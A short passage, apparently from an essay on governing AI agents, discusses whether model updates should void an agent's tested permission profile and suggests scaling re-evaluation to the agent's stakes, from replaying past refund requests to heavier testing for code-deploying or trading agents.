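Model updates are the hardest case. They are frequent and give an agent no new permissions, but they can change how it uses the ones it has. Hsu and colleagues would void a profile if the update could alter tested behaviour. That might apply to almost any update, and they leave open which changes need a full evaluation. For a refund agent with a low cap, it may be enough to run the new model on a few hundred past requests and compare its decisions with the correct ones. An agent that deploys code or trades large sums needs more testing, and its owner may reasonably choose to update the model less often.
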